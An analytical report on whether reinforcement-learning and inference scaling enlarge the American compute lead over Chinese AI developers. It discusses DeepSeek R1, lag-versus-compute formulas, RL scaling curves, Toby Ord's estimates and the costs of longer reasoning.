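# Whether reinforcement-learning and inference scaling make compute a larger advantage

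## The argument and how a compute advantage is measured

Compute is the amount of calculation used in building and running an AI system. Engineers measure it in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), hours of chip use, or money. The leading American AI companies have far more of it than their Chinese competitors, in part because the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Analysts have disagreed since late 2024 about how much this advantage matters. Around that time, developers began to spend heavily on training models by trial and error and on letting them work longer on each question, both of which require chips. Some analysts expect the change to favour whoever has the most hardware. Others point to Chinese developers who matched the first models of the new kind within months, using much less hardware.

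### Where the compute goes

In pretraining, the first training stage, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across a very large body of text. Reinforcement learning (RL) follows. The model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, and a scoring procedure grades each complete attempt, called a rollout. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. The third use of compute is inference, which means running a trained model to produce output. RL and inference overlap because the model has to generate each rollout before the procedure can score it.

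Dario Amodei's January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* says that developers mainly scaled up pretraining from 2020 to 2023. Amodei heads Anthropic, one of the large American developers, and campaigns for tighter chip controls. In those years clever engineering could replace some of the hardware. A pretraining efficiency technique is a change to the model's design, its data or the way it runs on the chips that lets a developer reach the same quality with less compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* measures a technique's gain by how much less compute it needs to reach the same prediction error, so a gain of two means half the compute. Amodei roughly estimates that every frontier company regularly finds techniques worth a factor of about 1.2, sometimes 2, and occasionally 10. Effective compute, the quantity that matters for how good a model becomes, is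 physical compute multiplied by the combined effect of better methods and data.

OpenAI introduced a model called o1 on 12 September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes how the company used large-scale RL to teach o1 to write out a long reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before it answers. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high school students, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%, with one attempt at each. o1 solved 93% when it made 1,000 attempts per problem and a learned scoring function ranked them. OpenAI also plotted o1's accuracy against the compute used for RL and against the compute used for thinking when answering a question. Accuracy rose in both plots, but the compute axes were logarithmic, so further gains required multiplying the compute rather than adding a fixed amount. OpenAI ran these tests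 on its own model, but other developers soon reported the same pattern.

### The claim and the reply

ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute* made an early case that inference scaling (raising performance by spending more compute on each question) favors those with more compute. It is a December 2024 podcast conversation between the host Jordan Schneider, *Chip War* author Chris Miller, and Lennart Heim of the research institute RAND. Heim said that a model that used to answer in one second may now take ten, and its chips can serve nobody else during that time. He also argued that a company short of chips runs fewer experiments and so gains fewer insights. Its model might reach 1 million users instead of 10 million, which brings in less data and revenue, so the company can buy fewer chips for the next model. AI systems also help with AI research, so a company with ten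 times the compute has in effect ten times as many AI employees. Schneider concluded that inference scaling strengthened the case for export controls.

The guests also had reservations. Heim thought reasoning was a young enough field that academics and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, could find new ideas, and that Chinese state subsidies could replace some of the missing revenue. Miller mentioned reports that chips cost less to rent in China than in the United States, which is hard to reconcile with a severe shortage unless demand was also low.

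In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with results similar to o1's. Ashley Lin and Heim responded in February with RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025). They argue that a more efficient method lets a small lab recreate an existing capability cheaply, but also lets a lab with hundreds of thousands of chips achieve more with the chips it has. They also ask why startups with little compute do not lead the field if scarcity leads to better research.

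In a commentary for RAND that spring, *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Heim concedes part of this argument. He expected Chinese models to match American ones within the year and argued that the American advantage lay in deployment instead. He compares a country with less compute to a manufacturer with few production lines, which can still build one flagship product but cannot build it in volume or try out many others. He put total American compute at roughly ten times China's, although the shares in his own chart, 77% and 12%, give a ratio of a little over six. His forecast of parity was too optimistic about Chinese models, at least on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score per model that the research organisation Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed on that index by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less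 than four.

The counter-argument rests on how quickly other labs followed OpenAI's o1. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, told Schneider (2025), in *DeepSeek and the Future of AI Competition with Miles Brundage*, that DeepSeek's R1 came about two months after o1. The gap was four months if counted from OpenAI's first announcement in September. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that training took 4 × 10^24 FLOP for R1 and 4 × 10^25 for o1, though it calls the o1 figure speculative. If both estimates are right, DeepSeek needed a tenth of the compute. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, credits China's practice of publishing model weights with keeping its labs close to the frontier despite their chip constraints. In testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Chan said Chinese companies were turning to algorithmic and engineering solutions because they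 lack the chips and capital of their American peers.

Amodei answered the R1 case with a testable prediction. He wrote that in early 2025 every company was spending so little on the RL stage that going from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains. Any lab with a strong pretrained model could therefore build a good reasoning model for the moment, but he predicted that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as spending on RL rose into the hundreds of millions. Brundage, who also supports export controls, took a similar view and compared the first reasoning models to GPT-2, OpenAI's early, unreliable language model from 2019. Both men accept that DeepSeek caught up, but they dispute that the episode shows what happens once RL training is expensive.

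### Better models, more users, faster research

The two sides often mean different things by "advantage". Benchmark comparisons measure who has the best single model. A country with few chips can do well on that measure by concentrating them on one project, as Heim's factory explains. R1's scores are therefore evidence only about this kind of advantage.

By contrast, serving capacity, the amount of output a company's chips can produce for users in a given time, grows in direct proportion to compute. With equally efficient chips and software, a company with a tenth of the compute can give a tenth as many answers of the same length, or the same number of answers at a tenth of the length. In Brundage's thought experiment, both countries have an identical model, the best that anyone could ever build. They would still want to run it on medicine, cybersecurity and homework at once, and to generate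 hundreds or thousands of attempts at the hardest problems before choosing one. The country with more chips could do more of all this. Long reasoning traces make the difference larger in practice because each user takes up more chip time.

Research speed depends on compute that rarely appears in comparisons of models. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that the training runs behind released models took 9.6% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. For two much smaller Chinese companies, over periods mostly in 2025, the shares were 12.3% (Z.ai) and 22.6% (MiniMax). The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. A chip shortage should hurt this work most. But a company that learns from frontier developers which ideas work can skip some of the exploration,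 which would raise the share it spends on final training runs. MiniMax's higher share fits this explanation, but Z.ai's does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

Faster research also improves the best model, but only after a delay, so equal benchmark scores in one year can be followed by a widening gap.

### Turning a compute ratio into months

A convenient way to compare best models is by lag, which is how long ago the frontier reached the follower's current level. The formula below links the lag to compute. It is a simplification made for this report and does not come from any of the sources cited here.

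Suppose that capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, so that each tenfold increase adds the same number of points. The leader has R times the follower's effective compute, and both grow by the same factor G every year. The follower is then where the leader was when the leader had 1/R of its present effective compute. Growing by a factor of R took the leader log R / log G years, and so:

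**lag in years = log R / log G**

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, through more chips, longer training runs and better hardware. Better methods contribute roughly another factor of three. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports that Ho and colleagues found the pretraining compute needed for a given capability fell by about that factor each year from 2012 to 2023. Multiplying the two factors gives a G of about 15. With R = 10, the lag is 1 / 1.18, or 0.85 years (about 10 months).

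The formula can also be used to convert a lag into an effective compute ratio. A lag of six months implies a ratio of 15^0.5, or just under 4, and Epoch AI's seven-month average implies nearly 5. If the physical ratio is ten, then better use of compute, including whatever followers copy, accounts for the difference, a factor of two or somewhat more. *Keeping up with the GPTs* reaches a similar result by a different method. It tentatively suggests that distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, shrinks a tenfold gap by a factor of several without closing it.

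These ratios are only as accurate as the estimate of G, and the part of G that comes from methods is poorly known. An older page, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends*, estimates that progress in methods is equivalent to doubling compute every 5 to 14 months, or multiplying it by 1.8 to 5.3 each year. For R = 10, that range gives a lag of about 8 to 13 months. The MIRI post estimates much faster progress, based on models from 2023 to 2025 that reached some capability level with less training compute than any earlier model. It found that the compute required fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. At those rates, a tenfold ratio produces a lag of only five or six months, with no further narrowing to explain. This estimate covers capability levels that someone has already reached, so it presumably includes much of what followers gain by copying. Using it to infer an effective ratio from an observed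 lag therefore risks counting that gain twice.

Diminishing returns to compute shrink the leader's advantage in points but not in months, because they slow both the leader and the follower. The number of points gained per tenfold increase in compute therefore drops out of the formula for the lag. Epoch AI's index illustrates this. Its frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning. At G = 15, a tenfold compute advantage is worth about 12 points at the faster rate and about 5 at the slower one, but the lag is 10 months in both cases.

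What does lengthen the lag is a higher effective ratio or slower shared growth:

| Assumption | R | G per year | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 15 | 10 months |
| Followers make up a factor of 2.5 through methods and copying | 4 | 15 | 6 months |
| The effective ratio triples | 30 | 15 | 15 months |
| Training compute grows 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold | 10 | 7.5 | 14 months |

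The last row is less remote than it may look, since Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter now grows about 2.5-fold a year. Copying can also become harder, which moves the effective ratio back towards the physical one. OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning traces from users from the start, citing competitive advantage as one reason. In July 2026 the German broadcaster DW reported that Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Chinese labs of distilling their models, an accusation Beijing rejects as baseless. If American companies can stop distillation, or limit their best models to selected customers, followers lose a source of efficiency that the leaders do not need.

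An efficiency gain that everybody shares does not change the ratio. The history of o1 fits this. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* finds that early reasoning models improved on three mathematics and science benchmarks about as much as they would have with ten times more pretraining compute. While only OpenAI had the method, its effective lead on such tasks was about ten times larger than before, worth about 10 months at G = 15. When DeepSeek reproduced the method in R1, that extra factor disappeared and the older hardware gap remained. R1's quick arrival is what one should expect when a rival copies a new idea, and it is little evidence of how the race goes once both sides have the idea and compete on scale.

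### Where the formula fails

Equal growth is the most doubtful assumption. If the leader's effective compute grows 15-fold a year and the follower's 12-fold, the ratio between them grows by a quarter each year and the lag by about a month. Growth rates could differ even if all labs use the same published methods. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the past decade's pretraining efficiency gains to innovations that save a larger share of compute at larger scale, so the lab with the biggest training runs benefits most from them.

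The formula also treats every month of lag as equal, but a lag may matter more at some capability thresholds than before or after them. Amodei's example is AI that helps to build better AI, which could turn a temporary lead into a durable one. *Keeping up with the GPTs* similarly argues that companies able to run more copies of the best models could speed up their own research and widen the capability gap while the compute gap stays fixed. The author thought the effect was perhaps noticeable in April 2026 and expected it to grow within a few years.

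Finally, a follower can be close behind the leader in one capability and far behind in another. OpenAI's human graders preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some ordinary writing tasks. Copying also saves more compute on some tasks than on others. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Epoch AI estimated that the saving in pretraining compute was several-fold on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and several orders of magnitude on MATH, a set of competition problems. A follower that is six months behind on an index averaging many benchmarks can therefore be almost level in competition mathematics and much further behind in work that nobody has learned to score automatically.

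## What more reinforcement-learning compute buys

Amodei predicted that reasoning models would be cheap to reproduce only until spending on RL reached hundreds of millions of dollars. Whether he was right depends on how much capability more RL compute adds and whether a lab with less compute can get the same capability another way. Developers publish little about their largest runs, but researchers have measured how much smaller models gain from more RL compute.

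### One training step

A training step begins with a batch of tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or coding problems with tests. The model writes several rollouts for each task, and the program gives each one a reward, in the simplest case 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training algorithm then compares each rollout's reward with the average for that task. If 4 of 16 rollouts succeed, the average is 0.25, so a success is 0.75 above average and a failure is 0.25 below. The update makes the tokens in successful rollouts more likely and those in failed rollouts less likely, and the updated model attempts the next batch.

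In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) normally used 48 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem. Each rollout could run to 14,336 tokens, so a single step could produce up to about 11 million tokens. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) gives the usual approximation that a model with N parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) needs about 2N FLOP to generate a token and 6N to train on it. An RL token therefore takes about 8N FLOP, compared with 6N for a pretraining token.

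By this count the update accounts for three quarters of the arithmetic. Generation still tends to take longer than the update, because the model has to generate tokens one at a time but can train on all of them at once. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) collects measurements in which rollouts took from 70% to over 90% of a step's time, and reports 49% and 58% in its own smaller tests. A step can also take more compute as training goes on, because the standard method trains on every token of every rollout. *Not all tokens are needed(NAT)* (2026) notes that rollouts often get longer as the model learns to reason more deeply.

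Some of this compute does not improve the model. If all 16 rollouts for a problem succeed, or all 16 fail, none is better than average, so the algorithm learns nothing from comparing them. Khatri and colleagues drop such problems from the update, but only after the chips have generated the rollouts. They also permanently remove any problem that the model already solves at least 90% of the time.

More attempts, or rollouts, at each problem raise the chance of a rare success, but they are an inefficient use of compute. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compares 64 rollouts per problem with 5 on school mathematics. The model learned more from each problem with 64, but it reached a similar final score with 5 and used much less compute for most of the training. When Khatri and colleagues held the total number of rollouts constant, changing how they divided them among problems made hardly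 any difference. A lab with many chips therefore gains little from repeating the same problems more often within a step, and has to use the compute for longer training, longer rollouts, larger models or new kinds of task.

### Why a long rollout teaches little

In pretraining, the text supplies the correct next token at every position. In RL, the model writes thousands of tokens and then receives one grade for all of them. A right-or-wrong grade carries one bit of information when success and failure are equally likely, and less otherwise. If the model solves a task once in a hundred attempts, each grade carries 0.08 bits on average.

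One full-length rollout in Khatri and colleagues' setup takes as much compute as pretraining the same model on about 19,000 tokens. If each of those tokens supplies roughly one bit, pretraining delivers more than ten thousand times as much information per FLOP as RL. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives a similar figure in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), where he writes that RL receives less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as next-token prediction. The gap is wider for long agent tasks. If a coding task takes ten times as many tokens and still ends in a single grade, each bit requires ten times as much compute.

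Bits are a poor measure of usefulness, however. Much of what a model learns from ordinary text has little to do with solving a given problem, while the grade in RL is directly about solving it. Ord also notes that RL can lead a system to solutions no human has written down, which is harder through imitation. Researchers have to train models for longer and measure the results to learn how much capability RL compute adds.

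### The shape of the returns

Khatri and colleagues wanted to predict the outcome of a long RL run from its early stages, as developers already do in pretraining. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, mainly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They first compared design choices in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, then combined the best ones into a recipe called ScaleRL and tested its parts in runs of 16,000. Finally they trained one model for 100,000 GPU-hours. Throughout, they measured how often the model solved 1,000 problems that they had held back from training. The results fit an S-shaped curve:

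**R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)**

Here C is the RL compute spent so far and R(C) is the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. R0 is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling it approaches as compute increases. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of the gain from R0 to A. A larger B makes the curve steeper, so the model makes most of its progress over a narrower range of compute. Each curve describes one base model trained on one set of data.

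An invented example shows what this means for a compute advantage. Suppose the model starts at 20% (R0 = 0.2) and has a ceiling of 80% (A = 0.8), with B = 1 and Cmid = 1:

| RL compute (C) | Pass rate | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25.5% | |
| 1 | 50.0% | 24.5 points |
| 10 | 74.5% | 24.5 points |
| 100 | 79.4% | 4.9 points |
| 1,000 | 79.9% | 0.5 points |

A lab with compute C = 10 scores about 25 points higher than a rival with C = 1. If both labs use ten times as much, their compute ratio stays the same, but the gap in scores falls to about 5 points. Labs with similar scores near the ceiling can therefore differ greatly in compute.

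The ceiling depends on more than the length of the run. When Khatri and colleagues calculated the model's final layer with more precise numbers, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. That change requires knowledge rather than hardware, though in the complete ScaleRL recipe it made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model. Longer rollouts also raised the ceiling but slowed early progress, so they overtook shorter ones only after more compute. Larger batches had the same effect. A lab with only enough compute for short runs could easily choose the settings that look best early and do worse later. Fitting a curve reduces this risk somewhat, since Khatri and colleagues could predict the second half of their 16,000-hour runs from the first half.

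Among the changes relevant here, using a larger base model made the biggest difference. The team applied ScaleRL to Scout, a model from Meta's Llama 4 family. Scout is a mixture-of-experts model, so only some of its sub-networks process each token, and it has about 17 billion active parameters. It passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute, and its ceiling was much higher. That fraction excludes the compute Meta had already used to pretrain Scout, and the two models differ in design as well as size. Still, the result suggests that a lab behind in pretraining cannot always make up the difference with more RL. In the invented example, the first lab never reaches 80%, while a rival whose better base model raises the ceiling to 90% passes that score at C = 6.

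A plausible reason for this dependence on the base model is that much of the gain from RL seems to come from choosing more reliably among strategies that pretraining had already supplied. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on 48,000 mathematics problems and compared how it solved 240 questions before and after RL. The trained model used fewer distinct strategies per question, and only 12.7% of its answers followed a strategy that had not appeared in the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. On many mathematics problems, the base model even solved more than the trained model did when each had 1,024 attempts per problem. But on BoxNet, a planning task where the base model rarely succeeded, RL raised the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. RL can therefore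 extend what a model does in practice, especially where success was rare, but the model must succeed at least occasionally for RL to have something to reinforce.

### How far the curves predict

In 2026 several groups described RL progress with a simpler, log-linear rule, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, without a ceiling. Cheng and colleagues cite Meta, which reported such gains in training scores for its Muse Spark model. The choice of curve matters for competition because a tenfold compute advantage stays worth the same number of points under the log-linear rule, while on the S-curve its value eventually shrinks.

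The log-linear rule and the S-curve are hard to tell apart over the range that researchers have tested. In the invented example, a log-linear line that touches the S-curve at C = 1 predicts 60.4% at C = 2, where the S-curve gives 60.0%. At C = 10 the line gives 85% and the S-curve 75%, and at C = 100 the line gives an impossible 119%. Cheng and colleagues fitted both rules to the first 200 steps of their training runs and tested the predictions up to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the log-linear rule. A version trained on mathematics and code levelled off, and the S-curve predicted its later average scores better. Predictions were reliable on mathematics but much less so on coding and planning.

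Khatri and colleagues extrapolated about as far. They predicted the pass rate at 100,000 GPU-hours from the first 50,000, and Scout's at 45,000 from the first 16,000. These predictions are useful for planning a training run, but they cover only two- to threefold increases in compute, on problems like those in training. OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for its predecessor, o1. Neither formula can be used to determine how much a tenfold compute advantage matters at the frontier.

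### New tasks start new curves

A ceiling in one domain does not limit the returns in another. When Khatri and colleagues trained one model on mathematics and code together, performance in each domain followed its own curve. Skill also transfers unevenly between domains. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Google's Gemma on the same mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model's score rose while the other's fell. Qwen improved at coding once the team added coding problems.

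This affects how large a lead extra compute gives. Take two labs with 100 and 10 units of RL compute and the same curve as before. If both spend everything on mathematics, the larger lab leads by 5 points. If both divide their compute equally among ten unrelated domains, the larger lab reaches about 75% in each and the smaller one 50%. The smaller lab can still match the larger one in a single domain if it spends all its compute there, but it then stays at 20% in the other nine. Any transfer between domains would narrow the gap. But as long as developers keep finding new tasks that a program can score, they can use extra compute to improve on those tasks even when scores on older benchmarks have flattened out.

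Developers also have to build those tasks. An agent learning office work needs simulated files and software to practise on, and a scorer it cannot easily exploit. A lab that lacks these cannot make up for them by running more rollouts, so compute is only one of the limits on this kind of progress.

### Ord's estimate and Epoch AI's reply

Ord based the best-known estimate of RL returns at the frontier on two OpenAI plots of o1's accuracy. The compute axes had no numbers, but Ord could see that each spanned a factor of about 100. Over that range, more compute at answer time raised o1's score on the AIME mathematics exam from roughly 20% to 80%, while more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%, about half the slope. At that rate, raising the score from 20% to 80% requires two successive 100-fold increases in RL compute, so Ord concluded that 10,000 times more RL compute achieves about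 as much as 100 times more inference compute.

Ord then checked the estimate against a later chart for o3. The score on another version of the AIME rose from 26% to 88% as RL compute grew by a factor of about 10,000, which fits the estimate well. He also found that o3 needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on two benchmarks. His rule predicts this if GPT-5 received ten times more RL compute than o3, but OpenAI has not published that figure, so the comparison supports the rule only weakly. His comparison with pretraining is even more speculative. Earlier estimates had equated 100 times more training compute with about 1,000 times more inference, and he infers that the same gain would take roughly a million times more RL compute.

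Low returns did not matter much at first because RL was so cheap. If RL costs 1% as much as pretraining, the total is 1.01 times the pretraining cost, and ten times more RL raises it to 1.10. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, the total is 2, and ten times more RL raises it to 11, or 5.5 times as much. In general, if s is the ratio of RL to pretraining compute, the total grows by a factor of (1 + 10s) / (1 + s):

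| RL compute relative to pretraining | Increase in total training compute for 10 times more RL |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09-fold |
| 10% | 1.8-fold |
| 100% | 5.5-fold |
| 1,000% | 9.2-fold |

Ord estimated that by October 2025 developers had increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the cost of training. The next millionfold increase would multiply the cost by almost a million. He expected perhaps one more tenfold increase in RL compute beyond GPT-5 before further scaling stopped being cheap.

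Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied in February, agreeing that adding inference often costs less than adding RL on problems a model can already solve with more thinking. Epoch AI doubts the 10,000 figure because Ord read the slopes from a few points on charts without numbers, and because outsiders cannot check the details that affect such slopes. Better algorithms can also make the slope steeper. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, ScaleRL had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the method DeepSeek used, although at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI had little reason to economise on RL while it was such a small part of total spending, and that developers have since put much of their effort into new domains rather than just mathematics and code.

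Ord's estimate that matching 100 times more inference takes 10,000 times more RL depends heavily on the slope. If better methods doubled the slope, 100 times more RL would be enough, so the exact figure deserves little confidence. Ord's point about cost is much more secure, because it depends only on how much RL costs relative to pretraining.

A steeper slope widens the gap in points between competitors but doesn't change how many months the rival is behind. On Ord's slope, a rival with a tenth of the RL compute scores about 15 points lower in the middle of the AIME scale. At twice that slope, it scores about 30 points lower.

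The compute required matters more to a follower. When RL used a negligible share of training compute, any well-funded lab could increase RL compute tenfold without buying new hardware. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL requires 5.5 times as much total training compute. At the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI reports for frontier training compute, a follower would need about a year to reach that level, although it could move faster by taking chips from other work. Amodei expected this change.

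### How much of training is RL

The few published figures confirm that RL began as a small share of training and grew quickly:

| Model | RL compute relative to pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI, 2024) | about 1% | Ord's illustration; OpenAI gave no figure |
| R1-Zero (DeepSeek, 2025) | 3.75%, in GPU-hours | DeepSeek's paper, as Khatri and colleagues report it |
| o3 (OpenAI, 2025) | about 10% | Ord's illustration; Khatri and colleagues report over ten times more RL than for o1 |
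| Grok 4 (xAI, 2025) | about 100% | xAI's launch chart, as Ord reads it |

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with RL alone as a step towards R1. This took 100,000 GPU-hours on H800s, a version of an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. R1 went through further training stages, so the whole project used more compute than the table shows. The table also mixes measures of compute. Rollouts usually use less of a chip's arithmetic capacity than pretraining does, so R1-Zero's share in FLOP was probably lower than its share in GPU-hours.

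R1-Zero's RL used 100,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $200,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. That is within the $0.1 million to $1 million that Amodei described for early 2025, but far less than what followed. xAI trained Grok 4 in a data centre with 200,000 GPUs, which could supply 100,000 GPU-hours in thirty minutes.

xAI's bar chart leaves much open, though. It describes a single company, and Ord thought in October 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached the same balance. A high share can also result from a modest pretraining run as well as from a large RL run. To compare labs one would need the amounts, which frontier developers treat as confidential.

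### Did open labs fall behind on pretraining instead?

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights and technical report of its model Kimi K3 in July 2026. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* summarises the company's view that developers can scale a model in two ways. They can train a larger model on more data, or they can use more compute for RL, inference and long agent runs, which Moonshot calls "post-deployment compute" even though RL takes place before release. Moonshot thinks open-weight developers moved fast on the second and barely on the first, with most models remaining near one trillion parameters. If these developers keep applying better RL to base models of the same size, Moonshot expects their results to converge and the best closed models to pull further ahead.

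The sizes of open models partly support this. Moonshot's previous model, K2, had 1.04 trillion parameters, according to a summary of the report, also titled *Kimi K3*. DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion and K3 has 2.78 trillion. The number of parameters active for each token is a better guide to compute, and it rose from 32.6 billion in K2 to 104.2 billion in K3, while V4 Pro has 49 billion. Trained on the same amount of text, K3 would therefore need about three times as much pretraining compute as K2 and twice as much as V4 Pro. DeepSeek had focused more on reducing the compute needed to process very long inputs. These numbers cannot establish how far open models are from closed ones, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of their models.

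There is good evidence that open developers kept pace on RL methods. Khatri and colleagues, several of them at Meta, looked for the best published recipe and took two important parts from the Chinese company MiniMax: the update formula and the more precise final layer. Nobody outside the labs can confirm that open developers also kept pace on RL compute. The spread between R1-Zero and Grok 4 gives no reason to assume that they did, and Moonshot's launch announcement for K3 (Kimi, 2026) doesn't include the model's RL share.

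K3's results are hard to attribute to pretraining scale alone. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) claims that changes to the architecture, data and training made K3 about 2.5 times more efficient to scale than K2. Moonshot also expanded its RL. It trained nine specialised teacher models, covering general, agentic and coding work at three levels of reasoning effort, and then trained a single model to reproduce their skills. Across training and evaluation, it created 51.2 million sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments where an agent can act safely. Moonshot says that K3 beat every other model in its tests except Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Since so much changed at once, the improvement could have come from pretraining, RL or both.

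If K3's main shortfall were in pretraining, we would expect it to do worst on broad expert knowledge and best on the coding and agent tasks that RL can target. Moonshot's own figures only partly fit this pattern. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert questions, K3 without tools is ten points behind Fable 5 but only one point behind GPT-5.6 Sol.

Bank of America analysts concluded, in a note reported by Tom's Hardware (2026), that combining large-scale pretraining with architectural work can still bring Chinese flagship models large gains despite limited compute. That is encouraging for Moonshot's strategy, and it weakens the idea that chip shortages prevent Chinese labs from scaling pretraining.

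The two axes are also less separate than Moonshot's scheme suggests. Scout's result implies that a better base model makes each unit of RL more productive, so a lab that falls behind on pretraining will get less from the same RL run. Ord's rough conversion allows a guess at the size of the effect. If 100 times as much pretraining is equivalent to a million times as much RL, then a 2.5-fold gain in pretraining efficiency is equivalent to 2.5^3, or about 16, times as much RL. With the steeper RL slope that Epoch AI considers possible, the figure is about four times. On either estimate, Moonshot had good reason to improve the base model before doing much more RL, and its richer competitors have the same incentive and more chips.

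## What longer reasoning at answer time buys and costs

A developer pays for RL training once per model, but much of what RL adds appears only when the trained model writes at length, and someone has to pay for that extra compute every time it answers. The compute can go into a longer reasoning trace, several attempts at the same question, or an agent that works through many steps with tools.

### Longer traces

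A model does about the same amount of arithmetic for each token, however hard the question is, so it has to write more tokens to calculate more within one attempt. A longer chain of reasoning lets the model split a problem into parts, use earlier results in later steps and start again when a check fails. Developers offer a setting, usually called reasoning effort, that controls how long the model reasons.

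In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord estimated how much of an early reasoning model's improvement came from longer reasoning. He compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed Anthropic had built it from. Using Epoch AI's data, he plotted the reasoning model's score at several trace lengths and drew a line through the points to estimate its score with as few tokens as the older model used. The difference between that estimate and the older model's score was the gain at equal length, and the rest of the improvement came from using more tokens.

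| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer traces | Share from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice exam) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The longest traces on MATH were about 30 times as long as the older model's answers. The mock AIME result probably gives length too much credit, because Ord drew a straight line close to 0%, where real curves flatten out. When he tried S-shaped curves instead, length still accounted for most of the gain. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier credited about half of the improvement to training. They compared the older model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in non-thinking mode, which still wrote about twice as much, so some of the gain they credited to training came from length.

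RL still mattered a great deal because it taught the model to use such long traces well. Ord's split is more informative about when the costs arise than about how much RL mattered. RL added very little to the cost of training the first reasoning models, but letting them reason at full length made each answer about 30 times as expensive. A lab that copies the training method cheaply still has to pay to generate the long answers.

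Ord's measurements cover one pair of models from one company. He could not test whether larger RL runs shift the balance, because outsiders cannot separate the effect of more RL from the other differences between two released models. Epoch AI adds that RL lets models do tasks that an earlier model could not do with any amount of thinking, although many of those tasks also need long outputs.

Ord also offers a rule of thumb that 100 times more inference compute raises a model's score from about 20% to 80% on many reasoning benchmarks. Besides o1's AIME results, he found this pattern for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on another version of the exam and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles. These returns are better than his estimate for RL, but they still diminish quickly. If a model scores 20% with one unit of compute, it needs nine more units to reach 50% and another 90 units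 to reach 80%.

The rule has exceptions. Some models level off below 80% on some benchmarks, and others improve at a different rate, usually slower. The rule also applies only to the middle of the scale.

### Many attempts at the same question

A lab can also run the model several times on one question and keep the best answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

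**1 − (1 − p)^k**

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, ten independent attempts give an 18% chance of at least one success, and a hundred give 87%. If the chance per attempt is zero, no number of attempts will help, and if it is 90%, one or two are usually enough. Repetition therefore helps most on problems the model rarely solves. The attempts can run in parallel, so a lab with plenty of chips waits little longer for a hundred than for one.

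The lab also needs a way to recognise the right answer. A program can do this reliably for formal proofs, and fairly well for code that comes with good tests. Elsewhere, developers use a majority vote or a learned scoring function. A vote fails when the model's most common answer is wrong, and more attempts make the vote more likely to pick that answer. With a scoring function, the more answers the model produces, the more likely it is that a wrong one happens to score highest.

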